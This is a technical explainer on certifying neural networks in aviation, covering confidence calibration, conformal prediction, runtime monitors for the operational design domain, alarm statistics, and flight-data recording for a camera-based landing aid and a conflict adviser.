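A traffic detector might classify objects as rotorcraft, fixed-wing or background. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give softmax scores of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the softmax score for rotorcraft to 99.7 per cent. The ranking is the same and the network has no more information about the image, but the apparent chance of an error has fallen from 6.4 to 0.3 per cent.

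Training encourages this stretching. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the cost function further by increasing the differences between raw scores. This raises its confidence on new images as well, including those it gets wrong. Softmax also divides 100 per cent of the confidence among the available categories. If the camera captures a hot-air balloon, the three scores still add up to 100 per cent, and most of that may go to "rotorcraft".

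The confidence scores of object detectors have a similar weakness. A score is typically the estimated probability that a box contains an object, multiplied by the class probability. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025), this score often over- or underestimates the true uncertainty and provides no statistical guarantee.

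### Temperature scaling and changed conditions

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, a variant of the Platt scaling that Cima and colleagues recommend as effective. The engineer:

1. sets aside labelled images that played no part in training;
2. divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax;
3. finds the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on those images;
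4. freezes *T* along with the network.

With *T* = 2, the raw scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "rotorcraft" falls from 93.6 to 73.6 per cent. The ranking of the categories stays the same, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. This is useful in certification because the applicant doesn't have to repeat the accuracy tests.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. An older five-layer network was less accurate but had an ECE of only 4.9 points before scaling, so an applicant can't assume that a more accurate network has better confidence values.

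These results apply to new images of the same kind as those used to choose *T*. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested calibration on images distorted by noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of intensity. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but fell behind under strong distortion, while ensembles, which combine several networks, performed best in most comparisons. This is a serious limitation for a landing aid, because pilots need its confidence value most when the image is poor.

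### Uncertainty about the runway corners

The landing aid's network outputs positions rather than categories, so there is no softmax score for the engineer to rescale. One solution is to train the network to output both a position *μ* and an uncertainty *σ* for each corner coordinate, using the cost

*L* = (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

where *y* is the true coordinate. A large *σ* reduces the penalty for a wrong position but increases the second term, so the network does best when *σ* matches its typical error on similar images. If the errors follow a normal distribution, calibration means that about 68 per cent of the true coordinates lie within one *σ* of the prediction and 95 per cent within two.

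Cima and colleagues point out that a learned uncertainty is only meaningful for data that resemble the training data. The network has learned where its errors were large in training, so *σ* will not necessarily increase for a type of runway it has never seen.

An ensemble is meant to help with that. The applicant trains several networks from different random starting weights, runs them on the same image, and uses the average of their results as the output and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose five networks place a corner at horizontal positions 251, 252, 252, 253 and 257. The average is 253 and the standard deviation is about 2.3 pixels. If each network also outputs a *σ*, the applicant adds the average *σ*² to the variance between the networks, because their positions may be close together even when each *σ* is large.

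Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and the applicant has to assure each of them. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single trained network, which engineers run repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its neurons each time. But the same input can give different results, which is awkward in avionics unless the applicant fixes the selections in advance.

The networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistake. If all five networks learned from images with a hangar beside the threshold, they may all use the hangar to place the corner. The spread of their predictions will then be small even when they misplace the corner.

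### A conformal threshold from 999 images

Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on labelled images to set a margin, and needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. For the landing aid, an engineer could define an image's score as the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions of the worst-placed corner. With an error target *α* of 1 per cent, the procedure is:

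1. Collect *n* = 999 labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Run the frozen network on them and calculate the 999 scores.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate the rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the 990th smallest score as the threshold *q*.
6. For each new image, draw a circle of radius *q* around each predicted corner.

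If *q* is 3 pixels, all four true corners lie within 3 pixels of their predicted positions with a probability of at least 99 per cent. To see why, note that the new image's score brings the total number of scores to 1,000. If the new image is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000.

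The condition is that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that shuffling all 1,000 images would not change their joint probability distribution. Nothing known in advance, then, distinguishes the new image from the others. Images sampled independently under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a new image taken over snow is not exchangeable with calibration images from summer flights.

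The 99 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the applicant might have collected. With 999 images, about one set in twenty will produce a threshold so low that the network's true error rate is above 1.6 per cent. Using the 995th smallest score as the threshold instead would give the applicant about 97 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. An authority should prefer that choice, because it certifies one system with one threshold.

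A further difficulty with EXP-04 is that the circle has the same radius on every image, so the system would show the same confidence on a clear day and in haze. The engineer can fix this by dividing each error by the network's own *σ* before sorting the scores. The radius for a new image is then *q* × *σ*, which grows with the network's estimated uncertainty. The guarantee holds even if *σ* is badly calibrated, although the circles may then be unnecessarily large.

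### How many samples a low error rate needs

A conformal threshold exists only if the rank *k* is no larger than *n*. Otherwise, the procedure asks for a score beyond the largest one, and the only safe margin is infinite. From (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) ≤ *n* it follows that

*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1

For an error target of 1 per cent, the applicant therefore needs at least 99 samples. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest error in the set, so one mislabelled image can determine it.

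Aviation authorities set targets for how often failures may occur, and these are much lower than 1 per cent:

| Error target | Minimum samples | Conventional target with the same number, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | "Major" failures on large aeroplanes, "Hazardous" ones on the smallest |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | "Hazardous" failures on large aeroplanes |
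| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | "Catastrophic" failures on large aeroplanes |

The conformal target is per sample, while the aviation target is per flight hour. At ten images per second, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 images means one error about every three hours. Most of these errors would do no harm if they were isolated, because the landing aid filters the aircraft's position over time. But Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from those that arise where the network had little training data or the task is harder. When an error is of the second kind, the next frame is likely to be wrong too, so the filter can't average the error away.

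Successive frames are also a problem for calibration. A thousand frames from one approach show the same runway in the same light, so they don't represent a new approach elsewhere. The applicant could treat a whole approach as one sample and use its largest error as the score. The guarantee would then cover the entire approach, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs, but 99,999 samples would require 99,999 approaches.

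Nobody will fly enough approaches to calibrate a landing aid for a "Hazardous" target. A simulator could produce the images, but conformal prediction requires calibration images that are exchangeable with those from the real camera, and simulated images would not be. Conformal prediction therefore can't by itself show that a network meets the target. A safety assessment could combine a network that errs on 1 per cent of approaches with a monitor that misses one error in a thousand, which gives an undetected error on 1 in 100,000 approaches. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail on the approaches where the network errs, and that is doubtful if both use the same camera image.

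### Results for runway images

Zouzou and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, applied conformal prediction to the step in which a vision-based landing system finds the runway and crops the image around it. If the crop cuts off part of the runway, the next step may miss a corner of the runway, and with fewer than three corners the position estimate becomes unreliable. They looked for a margin to add to the crop so that it would contain the whole runway.

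The researchers fine-tuned two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images. The test set had 2,315 images, some of them real. Each side of the bounding box has its own error, so they calculated four thresholds and divided the error target equally among them (the Bonferroni correction). With a target of 30 per cent, each side could fail in 7.5 per cent of cases.

The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and the type of margin, compared with the guaranteed 70 per cent. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to the Bonferroni correction. A simple calculation supports this explanation, since the coverage would be 0.925⁴, or 73.2 per cent, if the four sides failed independently. The margins averaged between 7 and 12 pixels per side, on boxes typically about 190 to 200 pixels wide.

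The unmodified detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When Zouzou and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the box also contained the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. Adding the conformal margins raised them to between 52.7 and 56.9, but lowered the scores on the standard measure by a few points. An applicant who reported only the standard measure would miss that the unmodified detectors' boxes often fail to contain the whole runway.

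A crop that may cut off the runway in three cases out of ten is still far from usable. A stricter target requires wider margins and more data. Even if all 2,315 test images were used for calibration, the lowest possible target with four thresholds would be 4/2,316, or about 0.17 per cent. The coverage figure also describes only boxes the detector has matched to a runway, so it excludes runways the detector missed.

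These margins are of limited use as a confidence indication because they don't change with haze or glare. One version adds a fixed number of pixels to each side of the box, and the other adds a fixed percentage of the box's size. Zouzou and colleagues suggest applying conformal prediction to the outputs of an ensemble, which would let the margin vary with the image.

Zouzou and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee relies on the calibration data matching the test conditions. A landing system can stay within its ODD without meeting this requirement. The example in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and roll angles up to 10 degrees either way. A calibration set spread evenly over these ranges would contain far more steeply banked approaches than real traffic does, so the threshold could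 be wrong for normal operations.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that outputs runway keypoints with their uncertainties. The researchers report well-calibrated uncertainties with sub-pixel precision on a data set of runway images.

A monitor can use the uncertainties to reject faulty outputs, which is what an applicant needs for EXP-07. The method adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal by checking whether redundant measurements agree. Four runway corners provide eight coordinates, while an aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, so two of the coordinates are redundant. The monitor calculates the best-fitting position and attitude, projects the runway back into the image and measures the difference between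 each predicted coordinate and the projected one. It divides each difference by its uncertainty *σ* and adds up the squares of the results. If the uncertainties are correct and the errors independent and normal, the sum exceeds 13.8 in only one case in a thousand.

This monitor rejects good outputs if the network underestimates *σ* and accepts faulty ones if the network overestimates it. It also can't detect errors that are consistent across all four corners. For example, if the network detects a parallel runway of the same size instead of the planned one, the corners fit together perfectly. An applicant would need another check for this, such as a comparison with the planned runway's position. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* describes separate consistency checks, such as on a box's shape or on objects that appear abruptly between frames, but notes that these require knowledge of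 the specific application.

### What pilots and controllers do with confidence information

The clearest experiment with pilots is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, which studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also received continual updates on its confidence.

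The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is good evidence for showing confidence during operation, because pilots can't judge from overall reliability whether to follow the advice in front of them. But the study doesn't show what pilots would do with a network that outputs 95 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time.

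In an icing experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave one group of nine pilots a display of where the ice was, another group a display of commands on what to do, and a third group no aid. Accurate information improved performance with either display. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, and the commands did more harm. These results suggest that an applicant should test a confidence display with wrong outputs as well as correct ones, particularly if the system recommends an action.

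Evidence on controllers is less direct. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload, but when it was unreliable, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. A confidence value might have prompted them to check the traffic themselves, but the experiment didn't test one. A value attached to each alert also wouldn't help with a conflict that the system missed, because there would be no alert. To catch such a conflict, the controller would need a general indication that the prediction is unreliable in part of the sector.

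Confidence displays can have side effects. In a driving simulator study by Helldin and colleagues (2013), drivers who saw how uncertain the automation was took over faster when necessary, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more may be acceptable on a motorway, but not for a pilot close to the ground, who should be looking outside.

Knowing better when to trust a model doesn't always lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with the help of a model. Confidence scores helped them to trust the model more when it was likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. A pilot in good visibility has such knowledge because the runway is in view. A controller who sees a confidence score of 60 per cent beside a proposed turn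 may have no better information than the radar tracks the model used.

### Checking a claimed confidence value

An assessor should first ask what a confidence value refers to. "95 per cent" could mean that the box contains a runway, that all four corners are within two pixels of their true positions, or that the aircraft's lateral position is correct to within five metres. The applicant should define a correct output and say whether the value applies to an image, an approach or a flight hour.

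The check needs labelled data that the applicant didn't use to train the network, choose the temperature or set a conformal threshold. If the applicant tuned the threshold on the same images that appear in the evidence, the result will look better than it is. The outputs should also come from the inference model, because converting the trained network into that model can change its scores.

In the earlier table, the detector was 95 per cent confident in 700 outputs, so about 35 should be wrong. Chance alone would typically move that number by about six in either direction. The detector made 70 errors, which is 35 more than expected and about six times the typical variation, so the assessor can reject the claim. This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. If they came from a few approaches, the assessor should count approaches instead.

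High confidence values are much harder to verify. If an applicant claims 99.99 per cent, a test with 1,000 outputs will probably show no errors whether the true value is 99.99 or 99.95 per cent. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the applicant needs about 30,000 independent outputs with no errors. An applicant with less data should make a weaker claim, for instance by having the display show only that confidence is above a limit.

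The assessor should repeat the count for the conditions that matter most, such as a low sun, wet runways and long distances. The applicant should name these conditions before seeing the results and have enough images of each. If the data came from a simulator, a smaller set of real approaches can show whether the same values hold with the aircraft's camera.

Finally, the assessor can degrade individual images and observe the confidence value. When engineers add haze to an approach in steps, the corner errors will grow at some point, and the stated uncertainty should grow with them. If the errors reach ten pixels while the stated uncertainty is still two, the limit under EXP-07 will not stop the guidance from reaching the pilot.

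## Monitoring the model in service and recording what it did

The applicant's evidence for a network holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), so the system has to detect when an aircraft leaves it. EASA expects the applicant to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05), and whether its outputs stay within specified performance boundaries (EXP-06) and a specified level of confidence (EXP-07). The applicant should include the monitoring results in the recorded data (EXP-08) and provide the means to record and retrieve the data people need to explain the system's behaviour after an operation (EXP-09).

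These are development objectives, so engineers choose the monitors and set their thresholds. End users see only the result, for example when the landing aid removes its guidance from the display. Under EXP-18, an operational objective, training and instructions should include procedures for handling what the monitors report. Under EXP-19, also operational, end users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. If engineers set a threshold badly, the warning will be wrong too often, even on a well-designed display.

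### Range checks and what the aircraft can measure

The simplest monitor compares each parameter with its limits. In the landing example from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the ODD allows roll angles up to 10 degrees, so a few lines of conventional code can reject an image taken at 12 degrees. Engineers can trace that code to a requirement and test it completely.

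However, the aircraft has to measure each parameter first. For the landing aid, an applicant could propose the following:

| Condition | Possible measurement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, altitude, lateral deviation | Satellite position and a runway database | Needs a second navigation source |
| Hard-surface runway | Runway database | The entry may be out of date |
| Daylight | Clock and position | Ignores dark cloud |
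| Good visibility | Contrast in the image | Snow can lower contrast too |
| Brightness | Average pixel intensity | A bright sky can mask a dark runway |

The landing aid shouldn't use its own distance estimate for the first check. If the network has misplaced the runway, that estimate is wrong as well, and the check could pass because of the error it was meant to detect.

Cima and colleagues describe brightness, contrast and entropy as image quality metrics. Contrast is the standard deviation of the grey values, and entropy measures how much texture the image contains. They suggest calculating the metrics for parts of the image as well as the whole, since the sun may blind the camera in one corner while the average stays normal. They also warn that normalisation can brighten a dark image until it passes the brightness check without restoring the detail the camera failed to capture. The check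 should therefore use the original image.

Someone also has to specify the ODD precisely enough for a monitor. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. The developer:

1. describes the intended operation, its users and typical scenarios;
2. lists the operating conditions of the whole system in a table;
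3. breaks the system down into functions and identifies those that use machine learning;
4. derives the ODD of the AI/ML constituent, with a range and a distribution for each parameter;
5. uses the ODD to decide on the constituent's architecture, particularly its inputs.

Each step builds on the one before, so an engineer can trace a limit in the monitor back to a limit on the operation. Some scenarios must place the system outside the conditions it was designed for, so the developer has to consider the fallback before training anything.

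The DLR researchers applied the method to PyCASX, a collision avoidance system in which neural networks compress a large table of precalculated advisories. The resulting ODD was more detailed than other ODDs for the same use. That gives a monitor more limits to check, but it isn't evidence that the monitor would catch the dangerous inputs. Collision avoidance is an easier case than landing with a camera, because engineers can compare the network with the original table.

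### Permitted values in unseen combinations

A range check tests each parameter separately, so it can accept an unusual combination of values. On a three-degree glide path, an aircraft is about 955 feet above the runway threshold at 3 nautical miles and 159 feet at half a mile. An aircraft at 900 feet and half a mile from the threshold would pass the check because both values are within the permitted ranges, but its camera would view the runway at a downward angle of more than 16 degrees, which the network's training images probably don't include.

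A limit on the glide slope catches this case because somebody knew that height and distance are related, but engineers can't list every such relationship. Dividing seven parameters into ten bands each gives ten million combinations. The 11,546 synthetic images on which Zouzou and colleagues trained their runway detectors could cover at most 0.12 per cent of them. Many of the empty combinations are impossible, and a network can generalise between neighbouring ones, but the range check doesn't show which gaps are harmless.

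### Monitors for the distribution

A distribution monitor estimates how unusual an input is compared with the development data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the parameters vary together:

*D*² = (*z* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)

Here *z* is a list of measurements from the new image, *m* their average in the development data and *C* their covariance matrix. Suppose that *z* contains only brightness and contrast, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 above average in both has a *D*² of 2.4. An image 1.5 above average in brightness and 1.5 below in contrast, which could show a runway in bright haze, has a *D*² of 45. If the measurements are normally distributed, only one in a hundred images like those in the development data exceeds 9.2. The monitor therefore rejects the hazy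 image, although its brightness and contrast are each within the ordinary range.

Instead of brightness and contrast, *z* can contain the network's activations in a late layer. The monitor then measures distance in feature space. These features capture much more about the scene, but because the network relies on them too, the monitor can miss the network's errors. For example, a straight stretch of motorway may produce almost the same features as a runway, so the network would mistake it for a runway and the monitor would accept it.

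Another approach uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The engineer trains it on images from the ODD and calculates the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², where *x̂* is the rebuilt image. Unfamiliar images should have a large error. But thick fog is mostly uniform grey, which an autoencoder can rebuild easily even if its training images contained no fog. An applicant could add an entropy check to detect fog, because fog removes texture.

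A density estimate assigns each input a value for how common inputs like it are. In a simple version, the engineer places a small bump around every development sample and adds up the bumps at the new point:

*p*(*z*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*(*z* − *z*ᵢ)

The monitor raises an alarm where *p* is low. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) similarly starts from data, but uses it to define the operating conditions themselves. The risk is that the ODD will omit any conditions missing from the data. If nobody collected data on approaches over snow, the ODD will exclude snow even though the aircraft will make such approaches in winter.

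Density estimates work for a few parameters but not for the 786,432 numbers in a camera image, because even a huge data set leaves nearly all of the space of possible images empty. Cima and colleagues recommend projecting the images onto fewer dimensions first. If the projected data have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but the converse isn't always true. For example, an upside-down image has exactly the same overall brightness, contrast and entropy as the original, so a monitor that uses only those three measures can't distinguish the two.

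### One input and a thousand inputs

EXP-05 mentions range and distribution together, but checking them requires different amounts of data. A single image can be outside a range or improbable, and the methods above measure that improbability. A change in the distribution only becomes clear over many operations.

Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 2 per cent of ordinary approaches and 18 per cent of approaches into a low sun. If the development data assumed a low sun on 5 per cent of approaches, the average error rate is 2.8 per cent. At an airport where 30 per cent of approaches face a low sun, it is 6.8 per cent. All these approaches are inside the ODD, so an onboard monitor that checks for departures from the ODD would not raise an alarm.

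An engineer with recorded data would soon see the difference. In 200 approaches, the engineer should expect about ten into a low sun, give or take three, but would find about 60. Cima and colleagues note that classical statistical tests are enough for parameters such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. An applicant can therefore check on board whether inputs are out of range or unusual, but needs recordings from the fleet to check their distribution.

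### Valid images that the network can't use

An image can pass every input check and still lack information the network needs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* therefore distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. Operational design domain monitoring checks the operating conditions. Out-of-distribution monitoring rejects inputs that deviate from the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitoring looks for anomalous behaviour in the network's internal states or outputs. The paper, by researchers from LAAS-CNRS, Thales and ONERA, tests this division on runway detection and proposes comparing all monitors with common, safety-oriented metrics.

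Valentin and colleagues define model scope more narrowly. An image is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features the final step relies on. If they are missing, the system should discard the output, however high its confidence. This could happen if spray hides the threshold markings and the network estimates the corners' positions from what is still visible.

The check is attractive because it connects the monitor to an explanation. An engineer who has identified the features that respond to threshold markings can look up whether they were active on a particular approach. But the check depends on that explanation being right, and the engineer could have mistakenly accepted a feature that responds to hangars.

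EASA's monitoring objectives cover inputs, outputs and confidence, but there is no separate objective for internal states. An applicant could offer a model-scope monitor in support of EXP-06, because such a monitor helps decide whether an output is usable, but should get the authority's agreement first.

### Checking an output when nobody knows the right answer

EXP-06 is harder to meet literally than EXP-05. Performance is the difference between the output and the truth, but if the true position were available in flight, the aircraft wouldn't need the landing aid. So the monitor has to check for signs that the output is wrong.

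The most direct check is to compare the camera with a second sensor. Suppose the camera's lateral error is typically 2 metres and the satellite receiver's is 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings is typically √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 metres. If the monitor's limit is three times that, 10.8 metres, it accepts a camera reading of 12 metres left and a satellite reading of 3 metres left, because they differ by only 9 metres. A limit of twice the typical difference, 7.2 metres, would reject that pair, but it would also reject about one in twenty correct pairs. The monitor can't be much more precise than the less accurate of the two sensors.

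The monitor can catch larger errors by checking outputs against physical limits. At 90 knots, an aircraft covers about 4.6 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. If the estimated distance falls from 1,000 to 960 metres in that time, the aircraft would have to be travelling at 400 metres per second, so the monitor should reject the output.

Checking for consistency over time is less helpful when an error develops slowly. If the lateral estimate drifts by half a metre per second, it is 10 metres off after 20 seconds, yet each step looks like normal flight. Comparing the estimate with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, would help because the sensor wouldn't record a matching sideways movement. If a hangar shifts the corners by the same amount in every image, the error may produce no apparent movement to compare.

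Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system with several checks. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far off course, or if the neural network's estimate of the centreline differs greatly from that of a conventional vision algorithm. A variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the autoencoder, also checks for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust it enough to use it to enforce safety.

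Conventional software can check a turn proposed by the conflict adviser. It calculates where all the aircraft would be if the controller accepted the turn, then checks the distances between them. Verifying one solution takes far less computing than finding the best one. The check can still fail if it uses the same wrong wind forecast as the network.

For some systems, the applicant can check predictions against what later happened. Radar shows within minutes how fast an aircraft climbed, so the applicant can calculate a climb-rate predictor's error rate every day. The conflict adviser is harder to check, because once the controller has turned an aircraft away, nobody can observe whether the predicted conflict would have happened.

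### How many alarms are true

Suppose a fleet flies 100,000 approaches and one in 1,000 is outside the ODD. A monitor detects 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the approaches inside the ODD. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 approaches outside the ODD, misses 5, and raises false alarms on 1,998 of the 99,900 inside. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are true.

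In a test with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the ODD, about 98 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be true. The share is low in service because the condition is rare, so an assessor should always ask for the expected number of alarms in operation as well as the two rates.

The applicant can change the result in several ways. The rates in this table are illustrative:

| Design | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
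|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Two independent monitors, both must agree | 90 | 10 | 40 | 69% |
| Two independent monitors, either can raise the alarm | Almost 100 | Fewer than 1 | 3,956 | 2.5% |
| Wider ODD, so that only 1 approach in 10,000 is outside | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

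Requiring two monitors to agree doubles the misses, even though it looks like the best option. The calculation also assumes that the monitors make unrelated errors, which is more plausible for a satellite comparison and an image check than for two checks on the same image.

In the last row, the applicant improves the product by retraining the network to handle more conditions, but a larger share of its alarms will be false because the threshold that suited the old ODD is too sensitive for the new one.

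The image rate also affects how often a monitor interrupts an approach with a false alarm. An approach from 3 nautical miles at 90 knots lasts two minutes and produces 1,200 images at ten per second. To keep false alarms to 2 per cent of approaches, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only about one image in 59,000, if the images are independent. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image would interrupt practically every approach. Engineers usually require several alarms in a row before issuing a warning, which filters out isolated errors but delays the warning.

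An applicant can also use two thresholds. The lower one triggers only a recording, so engineers can examine doubtful cases on the ground, and the higher one triggers the cockpit warning. Engineers can then study the 95 true alarms without pilots having to deal with the 1,998 false ones.

The 95 per cent detection rate is difficult to prove. If an applicant tests 100 approaches outside the ODD and the monitor detects 95, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 89 and 98 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of approach tested, so a monitor that detects snow may still miss smoke.

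### What an ODD monitor can't catch

An ODD monitor is no substitute for an accurate network, and it catches a larger share of failures when the network is more accurate inside the ODD. Suppose the landing aid fails on all 100 approaches outside the ODD and on 1 per cent of the 99,900 inside, which adds 999 failures. The monitor catches 95 of the failures outside and, by coincidence, about 20 of those inside, so it misses almost 90 per cent of the total. If the network fails on only one in 100,000 approaches inside the ODD, the same monitor catches about 94 per cent of all failures.

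Some designers hope to treat the network as an untrusted component and rely on a simple monitor to contain it. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes an architecture for unmanned aircraft that combines a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup function. Cima and colleagues point out that EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, and they raise three objections. A safe fallback may not exist, since a taxiing aircraft that stops on a runway can be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Recognising the unsafe condition may require a monitor as complex as the system it monitors. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so it can't make the network perform its function.

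The fallback is less of a problem for the landing aid, at least in good visibility, where the system can remove the guidance and the pilot can look at the runway. The second objection still applies fully, because a simple monitor can't recognise a runway. Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the filter and the out-of-distribution monitor together need a high assurance level, and that adding a simple safety monitor does not reduce it. They also ask for an estimate of how often unfamiliar data will get past the out-of-distribution monitor, which is the number of misses in the calculation above.

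### Three uses of recorded data

EASA distinguishes three uses of recordings, each with its own audience:

| Use | Who uses the data | Purpose | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's safety management | The organisation that operates the system | Assess whether operations are safe and whether mitigations work | Not necessary |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Find deviations in behaviour and changes in the inputs | Not necessary |
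| Accident and incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstruct the sequence of events | Necessary for airborne systems |

For all three, recording should start automatically before or when the system begins operating, and continue until it stops. The system can store the data itself, but EASA often prefers it to send the data to a dedicated recorder, and allows one recorder to serve more than one use.

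EASA sets the same recording requirements for operators and applicants. The recordings should make it possible to detect deviations from expected behaviour and determine their nature, time and severity. They should also show the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The system can capture what came before a deviation only if it is already saving data, for instance by keeping the last 30 seconds in memory. Operators and applicants also need complete and timely access to the data, tools to convert it into a readable form, and enough history to analyse trends.

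The recorder should save the network's outputs, the monitor values and the satellite position on every approach, as these take little space. Engineers can then look for approaches where the camera and the satellite receiver disagreed without an alarm. They also need the images to see why the two disagreed, so the recorder should keep these until someone has made the comparison. Saving images only when a monitor raises an alarm would keep the 1,998 false alarms and the 95 true ones, but not the five misses, which engineers most need to see. Saving a random 1 per cent of approaches hardly helps, because there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the sample contains any of the five.

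The operator's use assumes an organisation with a safety management system. EASA's example is a flight data monitoring programme, which some large aeroplanes must have. A private owner who flies with the landing aid has no such programme. The applicant may be the only party able to spot a pattern across the fleet, and will then need an arrangement to get data from individual owners. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that, before discussing detailed approval routes, authorities ask how the applicant will detect drift, degradation and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

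For investigations, EASA wants recordings from which investigators can accurately reconstruct how the system operated and interacted with the end user, including when communication or cooperation between the two broke down. This may require voice recordings, or images of what a controller did at the workstation. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps data for long periods without power and investigators can find after an accident. EASA notes that crash-protected recorders are mandatory on large aeroplanes and large helicopters, but on a small aircraft the applicant may have to install one.

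EXP-08 includes the monitor results in the data for safety monitoring, but the separate list for accident investigation doesn't mention them. An applicant could follow both lists exactly and still leave the alarms off the crash-protected memory. That would be a mistake, because an investigator needs to know whether the landing aid warned the pilot.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

EASA asks for the network's inputs and outputs to be recorded, but not its internal activations. If the network is frozen, an investigator who needs the activations to explain an error can usually recover them by running the same image through it again.

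After an approach on which the landing aid misplaced the corners, the investigator could:

1. obtain the exact version of the network that was on the aircraft;
2. run the recorded images through it and check that the outputs match the recorded ones;
3. inspect the activations, or cover parts of the image to see which of them moved the corners;
4. edit a suspected cause, such as a hangar, out of the image and run the network again;
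5. compare the image with the development data to see whether the monitor should have rejected it.

The investigator learns more from these experiments than from recorded activations, because the experiments show what the network would have done with a different image. Recording activations would also take more memory. At one byte per value, the images from a two-minute approach fill about 940 megabytes. The activations of a single layer with 32 maps of 128 by 128 cells, stored at four bytes per value, would fill more than two and a half times that much.

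The replay only works if the recorder stored exactly what the network received. Ordinary video compression changes pixel values slightly, and in a borderline case this may be enough to make the error disappear. The applicant should use lossless compression or show on test images that its compression leaves the outputs unchanged. The investigator also needs the recording from the start of the approach, because the filtered position depends on earlier images.

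If the outputs don't match in step 2, the hardware may have corrupted a weight in memory, or someone may have installed a different version of the network. Recorded activations would have helped to locate the fault, since the replay shows only what a system without the fault would have computed. A compromise is to save the short list of features that a feature-space monitor already calculates, which takes about 1.5 kilobytes per image for 384 numbers.

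Randomness causes a similar problem. If the system uses Monte Carlo dropout, the applicant has to record which neurons the dropout switched off. Some parallel processors also add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result. The applicant should establish how large these differences can get, so that an investigator doesn't mistake them for a fault.

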